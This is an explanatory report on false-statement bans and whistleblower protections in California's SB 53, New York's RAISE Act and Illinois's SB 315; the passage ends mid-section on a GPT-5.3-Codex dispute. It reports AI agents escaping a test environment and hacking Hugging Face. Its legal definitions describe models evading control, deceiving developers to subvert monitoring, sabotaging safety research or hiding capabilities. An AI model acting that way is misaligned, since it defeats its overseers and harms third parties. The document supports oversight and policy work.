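# Whistleblower protections and false statements in frontier AI safety regulation

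## Why frontier AI rules depend on honest disclosure and on insiders

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the largest and most capable AI models and the companies that build them. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

Under SB 53, a company needs no permission to train or release a model, and no state agency tests the model first. The company writes its own safety procedures, runs its own tests, publishes a report on the results and notifies the state if something goes badly wrong. Officials therefore see mostly what the company chooses to show them. To guard against abuse of that position, the law forbids false or misleading statements about safety and protects whistleblowers, meaning workers who report a danger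 or a breach of the law, from punishment by their employer.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois act

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, among other things. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom used his veto statement to call for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and this led to an expert working group.

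The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, yet waiting leaves the public exposed, and that a disclosure law produces evidence on which legislators can base later rules. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

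Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put this approach into law, though with less verification than he had first proposed. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

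New York came next with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores built it on Wiener's legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025, amendments followed in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits, a requirement that California had dropped. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini says the audit requirement takes effect later.

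Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so in practice their rules may work as a national standard. The White House's accord with the leading companies is voluntary, and federal bills to protect AI workers remain proposals. State law is also still changing. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions two further AI safeguard bills that Newsom signed in autumn 2026, so anyone relying on a particular clause of SB 53 should check the current code.

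### Which companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later training the developer adds to an existing model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the disclosure duties apply to large frontier developers, and only they face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

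OpenAI and Anthropic both exceed the revenue threshold. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* listed them in July 2026 among the companies covered by the Illinois law, which uses the same revenue figure. Google and Meta earn many times that amount, so their coverage depends only on the computing test, which their recent flagship models very probably pass.

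A complete list is harder to draw up and quickly goes out of date. When SB 53 passed, few models met the computing threshold. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cited a projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The list also changes with revenue, because the revenue test is reapplied each January to the preceding year.

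SB 53 creates no register of covered companies, and a developer knows far better than any outsider how much computing power it has used. Even determining who is subject to the law therefore depends partly on what companies disclose. The legislature, apparently aware of this problem, told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for criteria that people outside the company can verify.

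### What a developer must disclose

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer treats a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

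SB 53 leaves the framework's content to the developer. For instance, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment but need not commission any. Once the framework is public, however, the company must comply with it or risk a penalty. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

The second public document is the transparency report, which accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include the required information in the "system card" that many already publish to describe a model's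 tests.

| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Transparency report: risk assessments and results | Large frontier developers | The public | Before or at release |
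| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, exempt from public records requests | Within 15 days of discovery |

The developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

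The public gets less information than the state does. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents once a year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

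### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

These duties concern a narrow class of harm. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

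- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

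A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
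4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, a late change that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the concessions to opponents. The whistleblower provisions in California's Labor Code use slightly wider definitions. Under these, property damage from stolen weights is enough for the first kind of incident, and the model need not exceed the computing threshold as long as its developer is a frontier developer.

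### What the state learned from the Hugging Face hack

An incident in July 2026 showed how much can fall outside these definitions. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

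The public learned of the hack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced it on 21 July. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger number counts losses of control during testing and does not mean 80 successful attacks.

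KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it. Press accounts describe the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition and mention no claim under SB 53.

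If the complaint's figures are right, an investigation uncovered about fifty incidents that the company's public statements had left out. But that investigation followed a break-in that another company had detected and made public. When a developer skips a safety test, there is no outside victim to report it. SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's records or repeat its tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of the act supports this conclusion.

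### How the two rules fit together

The ban on false statements covers what a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For a large frontier developer, the ban also covers what the developer says about following its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The Labor Code provisions protect an employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

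A hypothetical case shows how one rule supports the other. A large frontier developer releases a model and claims in its transparency report that it completed a six-week trial of whether the model could help a novice produce a biological weapon, and that the trial found no meaningful help. An engineer on the safety team knows that managers stopped the trial after two weeks to meet the release date and that nobody analysed the results. Stopping early broke no rule, because the company's framework had never promised this trial, but the claim to have completed it violates SB 53 because it is a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The engineer reports this to the Attorney General. Her report is a protected disclosure because she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of SB 53, so the company may not dismiss or demote her for it.

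She can report a false statement just by comparing a published sentence with what she saw at work, but the Attorney General could read the same transparency report closely and find nothing wrong. Without the ban on false statements, she would have to base her report on danger alone, which would be hard because the abandoned trial might have shown whether the model was dangerous.

The link matters even more to employees outside safety work. SB 53 itself protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of a violation of law. A sales manager who learned of the abandoned trial could use that statute because the company's claim about the trial was unlawful. If the report had mentioned only "appropriate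 testing for biological risks", both she and the engineer would have found it much harder to point to a violation.

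## What counts as a false or misleading safety statement

SB 53, in California's Business and Professions Code, prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about catastrophic risk, including how they manage it, or about whether they have followed their own frontier AI frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

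The act defines its technical terms at length but leaves "materially", "misleading" and "good faith" for courts to interpret. The legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and in its findings called for "timely and accurate information" to reach the government and the public. Judges can also borrow from securities and consumer protection law, where courts have disputed the meaning of the same words for decades.

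### Whom the ban binds and whom the state can fine

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such claims about their compliance with their frameworks, which only large developers must have. Summaries of the law disagree about whether the ban covers every frontier developer or only the large ones.

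The penalty clause is narrower than the ban. It sets civil penalties for a "large frontier developer" that makes a prohibited statement, but the act contains no penalty for a smaller one. A company that trained a frontier model, earned $400 million last year and lied about the results of its biological weapons tests would violate SB 53, but the Attorney General could not collect a penalty from it under the act. This mismatch probably explains why the summaries disagree, because anyone who read only the penalty clause would conclude that the whole ban applied only to large companies.

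The gap could matter in practice because the threshold is based on revenue, not investment. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it has much revenue.

The ban still has some effect on such a company. The Labor Code protects covered employees who report the lie as a violation of SB 53, whatever the size of the frontier developer. The act also preserves remedies under other laws. California's unfair competition law generally lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that break another statute, although a small developer would no doubt argue that the legislature chose to spare it.

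The Illinois General Assembly copied this arrangement in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act bans false claims about risk by any frontier developer, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. New York's amended RAISE Act also bans false statements about catastrophic risk by all frontier developers and adds a further prohibition for large ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Enforcement in New York also seems to be limited to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which predates the amendments, describes civil actions for false statements only against large frontier developers.

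SB 53 has no rule on whose statements count as the developer's. A published transparency report clearly counts. Under ordinary agency principles, a chief executive's remarks about the company's products in an interview would also count. A researcher's post on a personal account probably would not, unless the company had asked for it.

### Which claims are covered

SB 53's ban on false or misleading risk claims applies only to catastrophic risk. It covers a false claim that a model gives novices no useful help with nerve agents, because a chemical weapon is one of the listed routes to catastrophe. It does not cover claims that the model is safe for children or treats job applicants fairly, though consumer protection law may.

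The ban also does not cover claims about a model below the computing threshold, however dangerous the model is, because the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. It is less clear whether the ban covers claims about a model still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a partly trained model may not have reached that figure.

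The rule on compliance claims is broader in one respect, because a framework must address matters such as cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. A large developer that falsely claims to have followed its own rules for guarding model weights therefore violates the ban, even if it said nothing about how dangerous the model is.

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements covers any "statement," wherever the developer makes it. A blog post, a sales presentation or testimony to a legislative committee can violate the ban as easily as a transparency report. The confidential summary of internal risks that a large developer sends to the Office of Emergency Services can also violate it, although far fewer people could notice an error there. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it.

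New York's original RAISE Act was narrower on this point. The law firm Jones Walker describes a ban on false statements in documents produced under the act. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* gives the wording as "in or regarding" such documents, which would also cover an interview about a published safety protocol. That article was written while the bill was still in committee. Under either wording, a developer could have given a false account of its tests in a speech without violating the act, as long as it didn't mention the documents.

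### Falsehoods, half-truths and silence

A false statement conflicts with the facts, as when a company says it tested a model for six weeks but tested it for two. A misleading statement can be literally true. Suppose a developer writes that "outside experts examined the model's ability to assist cyberattacks", when the experts had one afternoon with it and asked for more time. A reader would wrongly assume that an independent check had taken place.

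Statements of opinion are harder to classify, because a company that says "We believe this model is safe to release" may really believe it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If a California court took the same approach, a developer that had run no relevant tests could not defend "we believe" by proving it was sincere.

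SB 53 does not mention omissions. Leaving something out can still violate the ban if it makes an actual statement misleading, as in the example of the outside experts, but complete silence might not. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal securities rule against misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions, and a California court might well read SB 53 the same way. By contrast, the original RAISE Act covered "omissions" as well as statements, and a separate Illinois bill would make it a violation to "omit a material fact" in a developer's certification.

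California's disclosure duties partly fill this gap. If a large frontier developer leaves an alarming result out of the risk assessment summaries in its transparency report, it has failed to publish a "compliant document", and the act allows the same maximum penalty for that as for a false statement. A false justification for a redaction could itself be a prohibited statement.

The law still allows two kinds of silence. A smaller frontier developer has no duty to publish risk assessments, so it can withhold a bad result. A large developer that finds a danger in an informal experiment, outside the assessments in its framework, need not mention the experiment in its transparency report unless the omission makes something else in the report misleading. This is a weakness, given what the law's designers had in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that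 the expert working group had compared AI disclosure with the history of the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, in large part by saying nothing.

### Which errors are material

The materiality requirement excludes trivial errors. SB 53 does not define "material", so judges would probably start from securities law. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Frontier AI statements have a more varied audience, including customers, legislators, emergency officials and the general public. A detail that is unimportant to most customers may matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack.

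Context can make a small error material. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, when the correct figure was 14%. This would usually hardly matter, but if the company's framework requires extra safeguards at 13%, readers of the report couldn't tell that the model had crossed the threshold.

The laws also differ in where they place the word "materially". California, Illinois and the amended New York act prohibit statements that are "materially false or misleading", so a false statement violates them only if it concerns something important. The original RAISE Act prohibited "false or materially misleading" statements. Read literally, this made even a trivial falsehood a violation if the developer knew it was false.

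### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

The most important difference between the original RAISE Act and SB 53 was the word "knowingly" in the RAISE Act. New York's attorney general would have had to prove that the developer knew its statement was false or misleading. California's attorney general must show that the statement was materially false or misleading, but not that the developer knew it was. The developer's state of mind matters only to the exemption.

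A statement qualifies for the exemption only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Good faith means roughly that the developer honestly believed what it said. Reasonableness depends on what a sensible company would have done with the information and time available. An honest company that failed to make obvious checks therefore gets no protection, so SB 53 in effect penalises negligence as well as lying.

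The act does not specify who must prove that the exemption applies. Courts usually place that burden on the party that claims an exemption, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence about how it prepared the statement. If the Attorney General instead had to prove that the exemption did not apply, SB 53 would differ less in practice from a "knowingly" standard, because the state would need internal records to show that the company had been careless.

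Large organisations raise a further problem, because knowledge is spread among many people. A communications team may sincerely write that testing is complete while the engineers know that it is not. Under a "knowingly" standard, the company could argue that no single person both wrote the statement and knew it was false. Some courts would reject that argument, and courts often treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but the state would have to litigate the point. The argument would help the company little under SB 53, because publishing a safety claim without asking the people who ran the tests is hard to defend as reasonable.

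Whether the exemption applies depends on the circumstances when the developer made the statement. A claim that was reasonable in April does not become a violation because new evidence appears in May. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct earlier statements, but a developer that repeats a claim after learning that it is false makes a new statement and cannot plead good faith for it.

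### How California softened the rule

Legislators added the exemption to SB 53 late in the process. According to the committee, they added it and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to answer opponents' concerns. Before these changes, the bill prohibited false or misleading statements without excusing honest errors, and it set penalties on a multi-tiered scale based on the violation. The final act sets a single maximum, and the amount of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

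The cut looks even larger compared with the earlier proposals. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. Those penalties were for actual harm and imminent threats to public safety, so they are not directly comparable. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalties would have started at about $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for repeat offences. The original RAISE Act used the same two figures for breaches of its transparency requirements.

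Industry groups considered even a $1 million penalty too high. In a joint letter that the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could pay this much for "a possible paperwork error". They asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and that enforcement focus on material failures. The legislature did not add the correction period.

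The complaint is weak when applied to false statements, because immaterial errors do not violate the ban and reasonable mistakes are exempt. It is stronger when applied to the separate duties to publish documents and report incidents, since the act has no good-faith exemption for a company that misses one of those deadlines.

A $1 million penalty is a modest deterrent for the companies concerned. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for giving misleading information in response to a request. The total penalty in California could rise if courts counted each repetition of a false claim as a separate violation, but the act does not specify whether they should.

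### What New York and Illinois changed

New York dropped the "knowingly" standard when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled largely on SB 53. The new ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and Davis Wright Tremaine's description of it mentions no requirement that the developer knew the statement was false or misleading. Since the legislature was following California's text, New York very probably kept the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, which can be checked in section 1421 of the General Business Law.

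Sources differ on the new penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The second account is more likely to be right. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the bill's sponsor, also mentions $3 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois copied the same two-step scale from New York.

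The amended New York act also gives large developers a defence that SB 53 lacks. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, a developer may argue that another person, company or factor caused the alleged harm. This defence should rarely help in a case about a false statement, because the state can prove the violation without proving harm. But it might reduce the penalty if the attorney general argued that the statement had led to an accident.

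Illinois adopted California's ban and exemption almost word for word, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also requires large frontier developers to register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. A company that gives false information when registering can owe $1,000 a day until it corrects the error. The registration rule has no good-faith exemption, but it covers information such as ownership and contact details, so it has little bearing on safety claims.

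### One false claim under four laws

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test the final version of every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. The company runs these tests in March, trains the model for another three weeks, and releases it in April without repeating the tests. It then states in its transparency report that it followed the framework. This claim is false, and it is material because the extra training could have changed the results.

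The company could have come to make this claim in different ways:

- **Deliberate lie:** The head of testing warns the executives that nobody has tested the final version, and they approve the claim anyway.
- **Careless error:** The employee who drafts the report assumes that the testing team repeated its work in April. She does not ask, and nobody checks the testing log, which would have shown the truth at once.
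- **Reasonable mistake:** The company asks for a second round of tests, checks the log and gets written confirmation from the contractor who ran them. The contractor had loaded the March version by mistake because of a mislabelled file, and ordinary checks would not have revealed this.

The table assumes that the attorney general can prove these facts. It covers only the false claim and leaves aside the failure to test.

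| Law | Deliberate lie | Careless error | Reasonable mistake | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Violation | Violation | Exempt | $1 million |
| Original RAISE Act | Violation, if the claim is in or about a document under the act | No violation | No violation | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Amended RAISE Act | Violation | Violation | Probably exempt | $1 million, then $3 million |
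| Illinois SB 315 | Violation | Violation | Exempt | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original RAISE Act combined the highest penalties with the narrowest ban on false statements. It did not require a transparency report, so even a deliberate lie would have violated the ban only if a court accepted it as a statement "regarding" the company's safety protocol. The company would have owed nothing for a careless error. The later laws cover carelessness but have much lower maximum penalties.

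The missing test is a separate problem because, in California and Illinois, a large frontier developer can owe a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exemption does not cover that failure. If the company made the reasonable mistake, it would therefore avoid a penalty for the statement but could still owe up to $1 million in California for the missing test. If it lied or made the careless error, the Attorney General could seek penalties for both the statement and the missing test. Honesty would still count in the company's favour, since a court must set the amount according to the severity of the violation.

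The rule on compliance claims does not apply to a smaller frontier developer. But a false claim to have followed a cyberattack testing policy is also a claim about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so it would violate SB 53 whether it was a lie or a careless error. The developer would not face a penalty under the act in either case.

In Illinois, the ban begins in January 2027, a year before developers must publish a framework under the state's law. But most large developers will already have one for California, and Illinois defines a framework broadly enough to include it. From 2028, annual audits will make it harder to plead a reasonable mistake. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the act's requirements, and a company that has read about one can hardly be reasonable in still claiming full compliance.

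### Does the ban reward vague promises?

If the company in this example had committed in its framework only to "appropriate testing at suitable stages of development", the March tests might have been enough, and the claim in its transparency report might have been true. Critics of disclosure laws can fairly object that a ban on false statements penalises developers that make precise commitments but not those that are evasive.

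A developer can benefit from ambiguity even in a fairly specific promise. If a clause has two plausible meanings, the developer can choose the convenient one and argue that its claim of compliance was reasonable, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model illustrates.

The law limits how much a developer can rely on vague language. A framework that covers its required topics only in general terms might not comply. Developers must also publish and justify material changes, so customers and journalists can see when a developer replaces a precise commitment with a vague one. Vague language can also mislead. A company that calls its testing "extensive" after one afternoon's work gives a false impression, even though the word has no exact meaning.

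Developers have less room for evasion in transparency reports than in frameworks, where they can describe their plans vaguely. In the reports, they have to give a truthful account of past events, such as test results and the role of outside evaluators, and the people involved know what happened.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, made a related argument in a letter that the committee quoted. It wrote that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal minimum removes some of that pressure, but it does less to encourage developers to exceed the minimum, and those that do take on extra legal risk.

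The Illinois audits partly address this problem. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. An auditor with access to unredacted documents can detect a false claim that no outsider would notice. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, including the developer's own framework, and a vague framework is easy to satisfy. The objection is largely correct about frameworks. To fix this, legislators would have to prescribe some of the tests or safeguards themselves, which California deliberately avoided.

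### The free-speech objection

A developer could also challenge the ban under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. This argument is serious, though it does not appear in the committee's record of arguments against SB 53. People disagree deeply about how dangerous frontier models are, and a developer may join that debate in a newspaper article or in testimony to Congress. Courts are often suspicious of laws that single out one subject and one class of speaker, as SB 53 does. A statement also does not lose all constitutional protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours.

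The state's best answer is that most of these statements are commercial speech, which has weaker protection. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the US Supreme Court accepted that the government may ban misleading commercial speech. California's courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court included Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even those in press releases and letters responding to criticism. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but then dismissed it without deciding the question. A transparency report that accompanies the release of a paid product is more closely connected to sales than Nike's letters were.

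The ban may also be constitutional under *Alvarez*. The justices in the majority distinguished the medals law from long-standing laws against fraud, perjury and lying to government officials. Submitting a false summary to the Office of Emergency Services resembles lying to government officials, whether or not the summary counts as commercial speech.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a greater threat to the rest of SB 53 than to the ban on false or misleading statements, because the ban compels no one to speak. In that case, a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could use the decision to challenge the duty to publish frameworks and risk assessments. If a court struck down that duty, developers could stay silent about their models, and the ban would apply to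 far fewer statements.

The ban is most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge when it is applied to general opinions. Suppose a chief executive writes in a newspaper that talk of AI escaping human control is science fiction, and that the company's own models pose no such danger. The Attorney General could call this a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. To apply the exemption, a court would have to decide whether the executive's view of a disputed scientific question was reasonable, which is the kind of judgement the First Amendment usually bars the state from making. A court could avoid this problem by limiting the ban to claims that evidence can prove or disprove, such as whether a company ran a test and what the result was. That would preserve most of the ban's practical value.

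If a court treated the newspaper article as political speech, it might also find California's standard of fault too low. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The original RAISE Act applied only to knowing falsehoods, so it would have met that test more easily than SB 53 does, but it would also have excused the employee who never looked at the testing log.

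## How false safety statements are challenged

A challenge to a safety statement usually begins when someone notices a discrepancy, such as one between a published claim and a test log. To win a penalty under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to collect evidence, file a civil suit and persuade a court. By mid-November 2026, ten months after the act took effect, no challenge is known to have got that far. State officials and campaign groups have instead sued AI developers under older, more general laws, mostly laws against deceiving consumers.

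### Who may complain and who may sue

Anyone, including a customer, a rival company or a researcher in another country, may complain to the Attorney General about a developer's statement. The Attorney General has no duty to investigate the complaint or tell the complainant what happened to it.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. District attorneys and city attorneys cannot, although they bring many of the state's consumer protection cases, and neither can a customer who relied on a false safety statement.

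California's Unfair Competition Law offers a way around this restriction because it covers business practices that break another statute, as well as unfair or fraudulent ones. Local prosecutors can sue under it, and so can private parties that lost money or property because of the practice, although private parties can obtain only court orders and the return of what they lost. No court has decided whether a private plaintiff may base such a claim on SB 53. The argument for allowing it has some support from *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), in which the California Supreme Court let a private group rely on a criminal law against selling cigarettes to minors, which the group could not have enforced directly.

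Four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, are testing the limits of private enforcement. In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The plaintiffs cite a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, and they want court orders rather than money. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under this law, which is an obvious obstacle for a campaign group. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time and other resources to counter the practice it is challenging.

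### What the state must prove, and who has the evidence

In a false-statement case under SB 53, the Attorney General must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and the developer can then plead the good-faith exemption. Outsiders can establish some of this from public documents, but the most important evidence is usually inside the company.

| Point in dispute | What outsiders can find | What insiders are likely to have |
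|---|---|---|
| The developer made the statement | The published report, interview or post | Drafts, and the names of those who approved them |
| The statement was false or misleading | Contradictions between documents; tests of the released model | Test logs, records of shortened or cancelled tests, unpublished incident reports |
| The error was material | Thresholds in the published framework | Messages about whether a result had crossed a threshold |
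| The developer acted unreasonably or in bad faith | Public warnings before the statement | Warnings to managers, and records of what anyone checked |

An outsider will find it hardest to prove that a developer knew its safety statement was false. A researcher who repeats the developer's test and gets a worse result has evidence that the published figure was wrong, but an honest laboratory can also get a test wrong. An email telling the people who wrote the report about the worse result before publication would be much stronger evidence that the developer knew.

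California's Attorney General can subpoena documents before suing and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. This power is most useful when investigators already know what to ask for. If an employee can name a test, the date it stopped and the channel where the team discussed it, the state doesn't have to request everything. A company can still resist. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

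The state may also run out of time to sue. SB 53 sets no deadline for bringing a case, and California's default limit for suits to recover a statutory penalty for the state is generally one year. The limit under the Unfair Competition Law is four years. If the one-year limit applies, a false statement that stays hidden for more than a year could escape SB 53's penalty, unless a court counted the year from when the state discovered it.

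### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The rating means roughly that the model codes well enough to help cause significant cyber harm, especially if someone automates it or uses it at scale.

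Under the framework, a High cybersecurity rating can trigger extra safeguards against the model itself, rather than against people who misuse it. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The dispute is about what other conditions, if any, must be met before the framework requires them.

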